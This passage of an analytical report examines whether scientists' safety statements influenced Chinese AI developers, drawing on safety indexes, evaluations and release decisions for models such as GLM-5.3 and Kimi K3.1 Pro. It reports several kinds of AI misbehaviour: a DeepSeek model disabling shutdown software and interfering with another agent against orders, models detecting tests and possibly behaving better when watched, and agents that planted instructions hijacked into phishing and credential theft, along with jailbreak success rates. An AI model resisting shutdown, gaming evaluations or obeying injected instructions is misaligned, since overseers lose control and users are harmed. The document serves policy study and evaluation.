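By July the reviewers were less generous. They said the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected the regulations the companies operate under rather than their own initiative. They called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. In December, though, they had listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress.

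The reviewers also wrote in July that Z.ai has no published safety framework. That contradicts the institute's own record of the Seoul commitments but matches METR's list, which makes it more likely that DeepSeek was the first of the six main developers to publish a framework. DeepSeek published its framework in December 2026, five months after the reviewers gave the company an F in that area.

A company can raise its grade in ways that have little to do with testing. The indicators include a public whistleblowing policy, a signature on the EU's Code of Practice, support for an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and answering the institute's survey. Z.ai answered the survey both times. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond in 2026. Those four include all three companies with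 an overall F. Part of the gap between Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades may therefore come from whether they answered the survey.

Two leading IDAIS signatories, Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, sat on both panels. The index is therefore a fairly good measure of whether companies do what these scientists want, but it isn't independent of them. The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, as Axios notes. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies more leniently or more harshly than the other panelists did.

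### What Chinese testers found

Outside testers can assess companies' models without waiting for the companies to publish anything. Shanghai AI Lab tested other developers' models for its two *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports, and at least three other Chinese organisations have also tested models from other developers.

CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. In July 2025 it released results on how safe 15 models are for writing software. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. It left out most of the models' names, so the results don't help customers choose between Qwen and GLM.

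ChinAI highlights other findings from the CAICT report. CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers, and found that 6 per cent of it touched on sensitive categories. A company that filters only the final answers would miss this. Another Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which CAICT did not name, produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to trick it. Researchers at Peking University found that certain harmless-looking inputs could make R1 reason endlessly, which could waste a lot of computing power but has little to do with catastrophe.

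CAICT's tests for 2026 are also practical, covering coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated security tools. Companies register voluntarily. The government has also begun building its own benchmark for large models. The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

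Concordia AI's tests are much closer to the scientists' agenda. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers around the world on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores each model separately for capability and safety, because a model becomes more dangerous if its capabilities grow and its safeguards do not improve. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest risk index on record had risen over the preceding year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

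These figures follow the riskiest model in the world at any time, so a single developer can push them up. The rise in loss of control may owe more to xAI's Grok, whose risk grew sharply, than to any Chinese model. The trends for separate model families are more useful here:

- DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier at first and then safer on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
- Tencent's Hunyuan became steeply riskier on biology.
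- OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude stayed at a low risk throughout.

Concordia AI reported most of its safeguard results for all 15 developers together. On one set of hazardous biology questions, only 15 per cent of models refused to answer more than four-fifths, and 35 per cent refused fewer than a fifth. On a test with 31 methods of getting around a model's safeguards, 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss-of-control risk because a dishonest model may misreport what it can do. Weak safeguards were thus common outside China too, although no Chinese family consistently scored above 80 on the test of getting around safeguards.

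The most detailed public test of a single Chinese model came in October 2026 from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of trials. This fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

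The second figure shows that adding a single sentence nearly solves the problem, but the developer's customers write the instructions for their agents, and many of them won't think to add it. In another long task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with it. Fangcun found that the model could still put finishing the task ahead of caution.

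These results matter in practice because the model was heavily used, ranking first on OpenRouter in the week after its release, according to Fangcun. DeepSeek had no say over the results, since it gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access. AsiaOne calls the report unusual because a Chinese group publicly assessed a Chinese model.

### Tests by foreign governments

The US government has published the most striking comparison. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two results on safeguards, both for R1-0528, the most secure of the three. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

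| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick | 94% | 8% |
| Followed planted instructions that diverted an agent from its task | 12 times as likely | Baseline |

In the second test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details, all inside a simulation.

NIST had a political reason to publish unfavourable results about DeepSeek. President Trump's AI plan required CAISI to evaluate "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that American AI dominates. CAISI may therefore have chosen tests that make DeepSeek look weak. But Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and has no such motive, also found that GPT and Claude had the most reliable safeguards. The ranking would probably hold under other test methods, though the exact numbers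 may change.

A second American evaluation shows how much a company's choice of tests can improve its model's apparent performance. DeepSeek's own results placed V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent of hard hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's numbers were real, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of the company's tests, on graduate-level science. But DeepSeek had reported tests on which its model did well. It could do the same in a model card on safety without publishing a false figure.

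This evaluation covered capability and cost. It therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved since the 94 per cent of the year before.

The main chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, follows the best model so far in each field, so it tracks the frontier rather than any one country's developers. The institute found that models outperform PhD-level experts at the same three scientific tasks that the London signatories named, so the signatories may well have taken their evidence on biology from these tests. Because Chinese models are only about eight months behind the frontier, a Chinese executive could not argue for long that such warnings describe only other companies' models.

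### Models that recognise a test

All of these results share a weakness. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make a good score weak evidence of safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

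The finding comes from the laboratory Neo Research. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, nearly 80 per cent. Clement Neo, the laboratory's co-founder, thinks the important difference is how companies respond when models can detect tests. He said Western developers such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this problem, while Chinese developers have concentrated on capability.

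Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Its improvement over earlier V4 models may therefore be partly due to better test detection. Test detection is less likely to explain the 39 per cent, because a model adjusting its behaviour to look safe would presumably have left the shutdown software alone.

### Did the record improve after the statements?

The published figures from SemiAnalysis cover the whole period together, so they can't show whether disclosure changed after any particular statement. But even if all 31 results had appeared after the Oxford dialogue of October 2023, nine companies would have published an average of only a little over one each per year, so any effect on disclosure before September 2026 was small.

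Chinese safety testing began before the scientists' first statement. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, published a safety benchmark in September 2023, a month before the Oxford statement. CAICT's first evaluations appeared a month after the Beijing statement, but CAICT must have started work before the statement, because writing test questions, recruiting companies and running the models takes more than a month.

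Companies' behavior doesn't match the later statements any better. After the Oxford, Beijing and Venice dialogues, DeepSeek's most secure model still answered nearly every malicious request in the American test. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 focused on deception and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while progress on loss of control had stalled. These results cover developers worldwide, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if companies had followed the Shanghai statement. The better safeguards can't be a response to the London dialogue either, because the quarter ended before it began.

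All three Chinese companies' scores on the index fell between its two editions, by 0.55 points for DeepSeek, 0.24 for Z.ai and 0.11 for Alibaba. This is weak evidence that the London statement had no effect, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about six weeks after the scientists met. A company would hardly have had time to agree on a new test, run it and publish the result.

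Most of the encouraging signs, including Tencent's system card for Hy4 and the outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, came in the autumn, after both the index and the SemiAnalysis count had closed or nearly closed. They followed the London statement by several months, but they also followed the Hugging Face attack, Xi's speech in Shanghai and the start of official talks with Washington. The timing alone doesn't show which of these events caused them, and anyone who credits the scientists has to explain why four earlier statements had so little effect on what companies published.

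### Do companies with ties to signatories score better?

Z.ai has the closest ties to signatories and ranked first among the Chinese companies in both editions of the index. On a four-point scale, its lead over the next Chinese company was 0.10 points in December 2025 and 0.01 in July 2026, which is negligible. With three Chinese companies in the index, Z.ai had a one-in-three chance of ranking first by luck. The second first-place result adds little evidence, because mostly the same people graded mostly the same indicators both times.

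The reviewers found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. In December they noted that it let outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship, which is close to the independent scrutiny that the Venice signatories wanted. In July they mentioned safety research built into its products and some preparation for incidents. But Alibaba, which has hardly any known ties, also got credit for disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave. Both companies got an F in testing for dangerous capabilities, the area that matters most here.

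Other measures either support the same conclusion or are inconclusive. In Concordia AI's 2025 figures, DeepSeek and Alibaba became safer on biology while Tencent became riskier, although neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had closer ties than Tencent. CAICT tested four GLM models but withheld most of the names. ByteDance, which has the second-closest ties, would be the best second case, but the index omits it, Tencent and Moonshot.

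ByteDance may soon provide a better test of whether the ties matter. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that the company had a new safety department. If ByteDance publishes test results on biological weapons and self-replication with its next flagship model, and DeepSeek and Moonshot do not do so with theirs, that would be some evidence that the ties matter. If all three publish such results at about the same time, a new rule or pressure from customers would be a more likely explanation.

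## Release decisions changed on safety grounds

Safety testing protects people only if the company acts on the results, by changing the model or limiting who can have it. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent each did this with a flagship model and gave safety as the reason. It is doubtful that safety changed what DeepSeek or Alibaba released, although both took steps that look like progress on safety.

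### GLM-5.3 and its hacking skills

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed two more weeks of testing and stronger safeguards, according to the Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which developers train an existing base model on particular kinds of task. The table combines figures from KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on Z.ai's model card, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). (Reports differ on whether the Anthropic model was Fable 5 or Mythos 5.)

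| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models at finding flaws, but it completed only about half as many attack tasks as Anthropic's model. It improved most at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Its scores there more than doubled in about two months.

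Z.ai called these skills "emergent" and wrote that they had developed faster than it expected. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai may not have foreseen how much this training would also improve the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it could have tested for such side effects during training.

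### What the delay achieved

During the two weeks, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. eWeek describes a less restrictive arrangement, in which Z.ai reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

Z.ai also added protections. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training that teaches it to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carries over to the released weights, and users can undo it. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

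What Z.ai checked is much less clear. In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company says the model's cyber skills prompted two additional weeks of comprehensive safety assessment. KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities worked with Z.ai and several security firms on trials that found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The trials showed how useful the model could be to defenders, but they were not a review of whether Z.ai should publish the weights.

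Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. Anyone may download, modify and sell the model, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a safety review by Z.ai before offering it to customers as a service. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause affects the biggest cloud providers, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect. It does not restrict a criminal gang that runs the model on its own machines.

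A gang would need powerful hardware to run the model, since even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. KIberblick argues that anyone who can afford such hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. But a commercial model is less useful to an attacker because its provider can refuse requests and close accounts.

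Tests after the release suggest that the refusal training was weak. On 17 September CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and gains if customers distrust open models. But anyone with the weights can repeat the tests, and the safeguards would look weak even if the true success rate were well below 64 per cent.

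Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab before Z.ai had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. He took this as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Concordia AI later wrote a framework with Z.ai staff, so Wagner is not a disinterested judge. His main claim is still probably right, but it covers only publicly stated reasons. A company could have delayed a model earlier without saying why.

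### Releases without a safety delay

A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights is not unusual in itself. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to The Wire China, and had already promised to release the weights on 27 July, which it did.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Gap | Safety reason reported for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | No |
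| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27 August | 27 August | None | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | By 5 November | About 12 days | No |

Z.ai's safety delay was thus only three days longer than Moonshot's ordinary one. GLM-5.3's delay stands out more for its stated reason and the early access for defenders than for its length.

Moonshot had a reason to reconsider releasing K3's weights. On 23 July, four days before the release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published a preliminary evaluation in which K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, according to Forkast, well below the 54.4 per cent that GLM-5.3 reached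 a few weeks later. Moonshot could reasonably have decided that K3 was not good enough at hacking to justify withholding the weights, but no report of the release describes such a decision.

GLM-5.3-Flash is a closer comparison because the same company released it during the same two weeks. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai had let people test the model under the name Ox Alpha, then revealed its identity and published its weights together on 27 August. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with about 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and a standard MIT licence without the review clause. If Flash is much less capable at hacking, treating it differently makes sense. Z.ai may also have assessed both models during those two weeks. Either way, the company had not adopted a general rule of delaying the release of weights.

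### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi

Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the material it used to train its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security content scattered through the general training data and security tasks among the problems the model practised on. For the open release, engineers removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

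They then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal defences switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passed if it made the target run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the data removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
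| Released model | 81.0% | 19.0% |

Moonshot doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved four out of five tasks and outperformed K3. Maier calls the reduction in performance more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. An attacker with a list of targets would hardly notice the change, since they could move on to the next target after a failure.

It is nonetheless the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer changing a model's training for safety and publishing the effect. The company gave up some performance on a skill that customers value, but probably not much, because the model still beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of practical coding. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November, so outsiders can test the released version. They can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered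 version, and publishing that would defeat Moonshot's purpose.

A well-funded group could also get around the filter by training K3 on security tasks itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* confirms that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, and Moonshot can't stop others from training K3 because the weights have been public since July.

Moonshot defended publishing the weights by pointing out that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as people who maintain old software that nobody else inspects. The comparison with closed models has the same weakness as the tiers in DeepSeek's policy, because both standards loosen as competitors improve.

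### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent announced its Hy4 model on 4 November. Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards within days and presented this as part of a commitment to responsible open-source development. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

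Leaving out hacking data would do little to prevent biological misuse, so Tencent may also have filtered biology data. Outsiders could check by asking Hy4 questions about virology. If Tencent did filter it, Hy4 would be the first known flagship from the six main developers to follow the London request on open-weight models.

The 81-page system card is a bigger departure from past practice than the filter. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a document. She does not name the evaluators or explain why Tencent invited them. If they were from Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI, people close to the signatories contributed to the card, but if they were from a commercial security firm, their involvement would show only that Tencent wanted a second opinion.

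The card also can't show by itself that testing affected the release. Tencent had already announced that it would publish the weights when the card became available. To demonstrate an effect, the card would have to describe a test result that led Tencent to delay, retrain or restrict the model.

### DeepSeek's test and Alibaba's closed model

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control. The test has a direct link to a signatory, because Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the Shanghai statement on this danger. But developers were already using V4 Pro in August, three months before the results came out, so the test could not have affected whether the public got the model. It may affect the next model, now that DeepSeek has a written policy on when to publish weights.

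Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed and announced new guardrails. Thorbecke counts this among the signs that Chinese companies are taking safety more seriously, but she gives no explanation from Alibaba. If Alibaba had closed the model because it was dangerous, it would have had good reason to say so publicly, as Z.ai did. Alibaba had also kept the top version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons.

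### Applying the tests of cause

The table applies four of the five tests to each case. The fifth, other possible causes, needs more room.

| Case | Timing | Wording or content | Participation | Comparison between firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3 | Four months after the London statement | Delay and early access for defenders, both London requests; no published threshold | Two signatories lead the company; their part in the decision is unknown | Closest ties, and first to give safety as a reason |
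| Moonshot filters K3.1 Pro | Six months after London | Filters training data, but for hacking; London asked for this in biology | None known | Changed its training more openly than Z.ai, with hardly any ties |
| Tencent limits Hy4's data and publishes a card | Over six months after London | Filtering, and the outside scrutiny that Venice asked for | Depends on who the evaluators were | Fullest disclosure, with weak ties |
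| DeepSeek commissions a test of V4 Pro | Sixteen months after the Shanghai statement | Loss of control, Shanghai's main subject | A signatory's organisation did the work | No earlier ties known |
| Alibaba keeps its best model closed | After London, but it had done the same before | No stated reason to compare | None known | Other developers published their flagships |

Z.ai's delay seems closest to what the scientists asked for. In London they wanted developers to hold back models with dangerous cyber skills and give vetted defenders access first, and Z.ai did both. But Anthropic had done the same that spring, giving its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models at launch, so it was certainly watching the company.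 Either the London text or Anthropic's example could explain the delay, but Anthropic's example also gave engineers a worked-out method to copy.

Z.ai also fell short of the London text's most demanding request, which was for developers and governments to agree in advance on the capability level that triggers a delay. Z.ai decided to delay after seeing the results, set the two-week period itself and published on the last day. Defenders would have struggled to repair thousands of flaws in that time, and hospitals often take months to install an update that already exists.

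Moonshot is the hardest case to explain if personal ties matter. It has no known signatory among its leaders, advisers or research partners, yet it made a more definite change than the company that two signatories lead. The scientists' published texts could still have influenced Moonshot, but filtering dangerous data was already familiar advice. TC260 had recommended it for weapons data in 2025.

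The dates are also evidence against simple imitation between Chinese companies. Tencent announced Hy4 eleven days after Moonshot described its filter, which is too little time to choose new data and retrain a flagship model. The two companies probably made similar decisions separately during the summer or early autumn, in response to something that affected both. The Hugging Face attack in July and GLM-5.3 in August are obvious candidates.

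### Pressure from Beijing

Pressure from the commerce ministry explains Z.ai's delay at least as well as the London statement does. Z.ai had taken part in the ministry's talks on foreign access, which CNAS (2026) says were reported on 8 July, nine days before Xi's speech and about five weeks before the launch of GLM-5.3.

In July Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, predicted that Beijing would reconcile its support for open models with its security worries by delaying the release of weights. Customers could use a new model online at once, but the developer would need to pass a strict security assessment or get a licence before releasing the weights. Within weeks, Z.ai had imposed a mild version of this delay on itself. A company that expects compulsory reviews has good reason to show officials that a voluntary one works. This explanation also fits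 GLM-5.3-Flash, since the ministry was concerned with the most advanced models.

Schaefer's account of the government's motives makes this more plausible. She thought Beijing would be blamed if someone used an open Chinese model against Chinese power stations or another country. She also thought a permanent export ban would waste China's best chance yet to win foreign users for its technology. Officials with both worries would welcome companies dealing with the hacking risk themselves. However, there is no report that anyone in government asked Z.ai to wait.

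The draft export controls of 16 October are a much worse explanation for Moonshot's filter, although they cover AI tools for writing malicious code and finding flaws. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only eight days later, so it must have chosen the training data before the draft appeared. The draft may have affected how prominently the company advertised the filter.

### Pressure from Washington

American officials threatened Moonshot in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused it of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a competitor's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, an export blacklist, would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. Moonshot still published K3's weights on schedule. Removing hacking data would not address an accusation of copying, so the sanctions threat explains little about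 K3.1 Pro.

Government testing is a more plausible cause. In July the British and American institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent exploit development, and Moonshot's next flagship came with a measured reduction in exploit development. That finding matches the change more closely than anything in the scientists' statements, and the three months between its publication and the new model would have been enough to filter data and repeat the post-training. Neither Baptista nor Maier reports that Moonshot mentioned the evaluation, so this too is an inference. By August the US government was also considering rules for open models with strong cyber capabilities, which gave every Chinese developer with American users a reason to look careful about hacking in particular.

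Hacking is also the main concern in the companies' own explanations. Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all cited it, and only DeepSeek's commissioned test dealt with loss of control. This fits what foreign visitors heard at the World AI Conference that summer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that proposals about loss of control seem unlikely to gain much support, while shared work against criminals in cyber, biological and chemical fields has better prospects. The London signatories wrote mostly about misuse, perhaps for the same reason. If their statement had moved the companies, though, biology would probably appear about as often as hacking, because the signatories gave it similar weight and their most specific request to open-weight developers concerned biology.

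### Customers and commercial reasons

Customers may have discouraged developers from tightening safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried American models for its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead. Security teams that had the same experience will want a Chinese model because it refuses less, and a developer that tightens its safeguards risks losing them. A bank choosing a model for its call centre might prefer a stricter one, but no customer is known to have asked for any of the five steps.

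Z.ai lost little by delaying the publication of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and may even have gained from it. Nobody else could host the model during that time, and the company got worldwide coverage for a model supposedly too good at hacking to publish at once. Even so, Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4 per cent on the day of the launch, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable". A company in that position can delay publication for two weeks much more easily than it can decide never to publish.

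Alibaba most likely kept its model closed for commercial reasons, because it rents out computing power and earns more when customers can't run the model elsewhere. The motive doesn't affect the risk of misuse as long as the weights stay on Alibaba's servers, but it matters for the next model, because a company that closes its weights to sell cloud services will open them again when that is better for business, however dangerous the model is.
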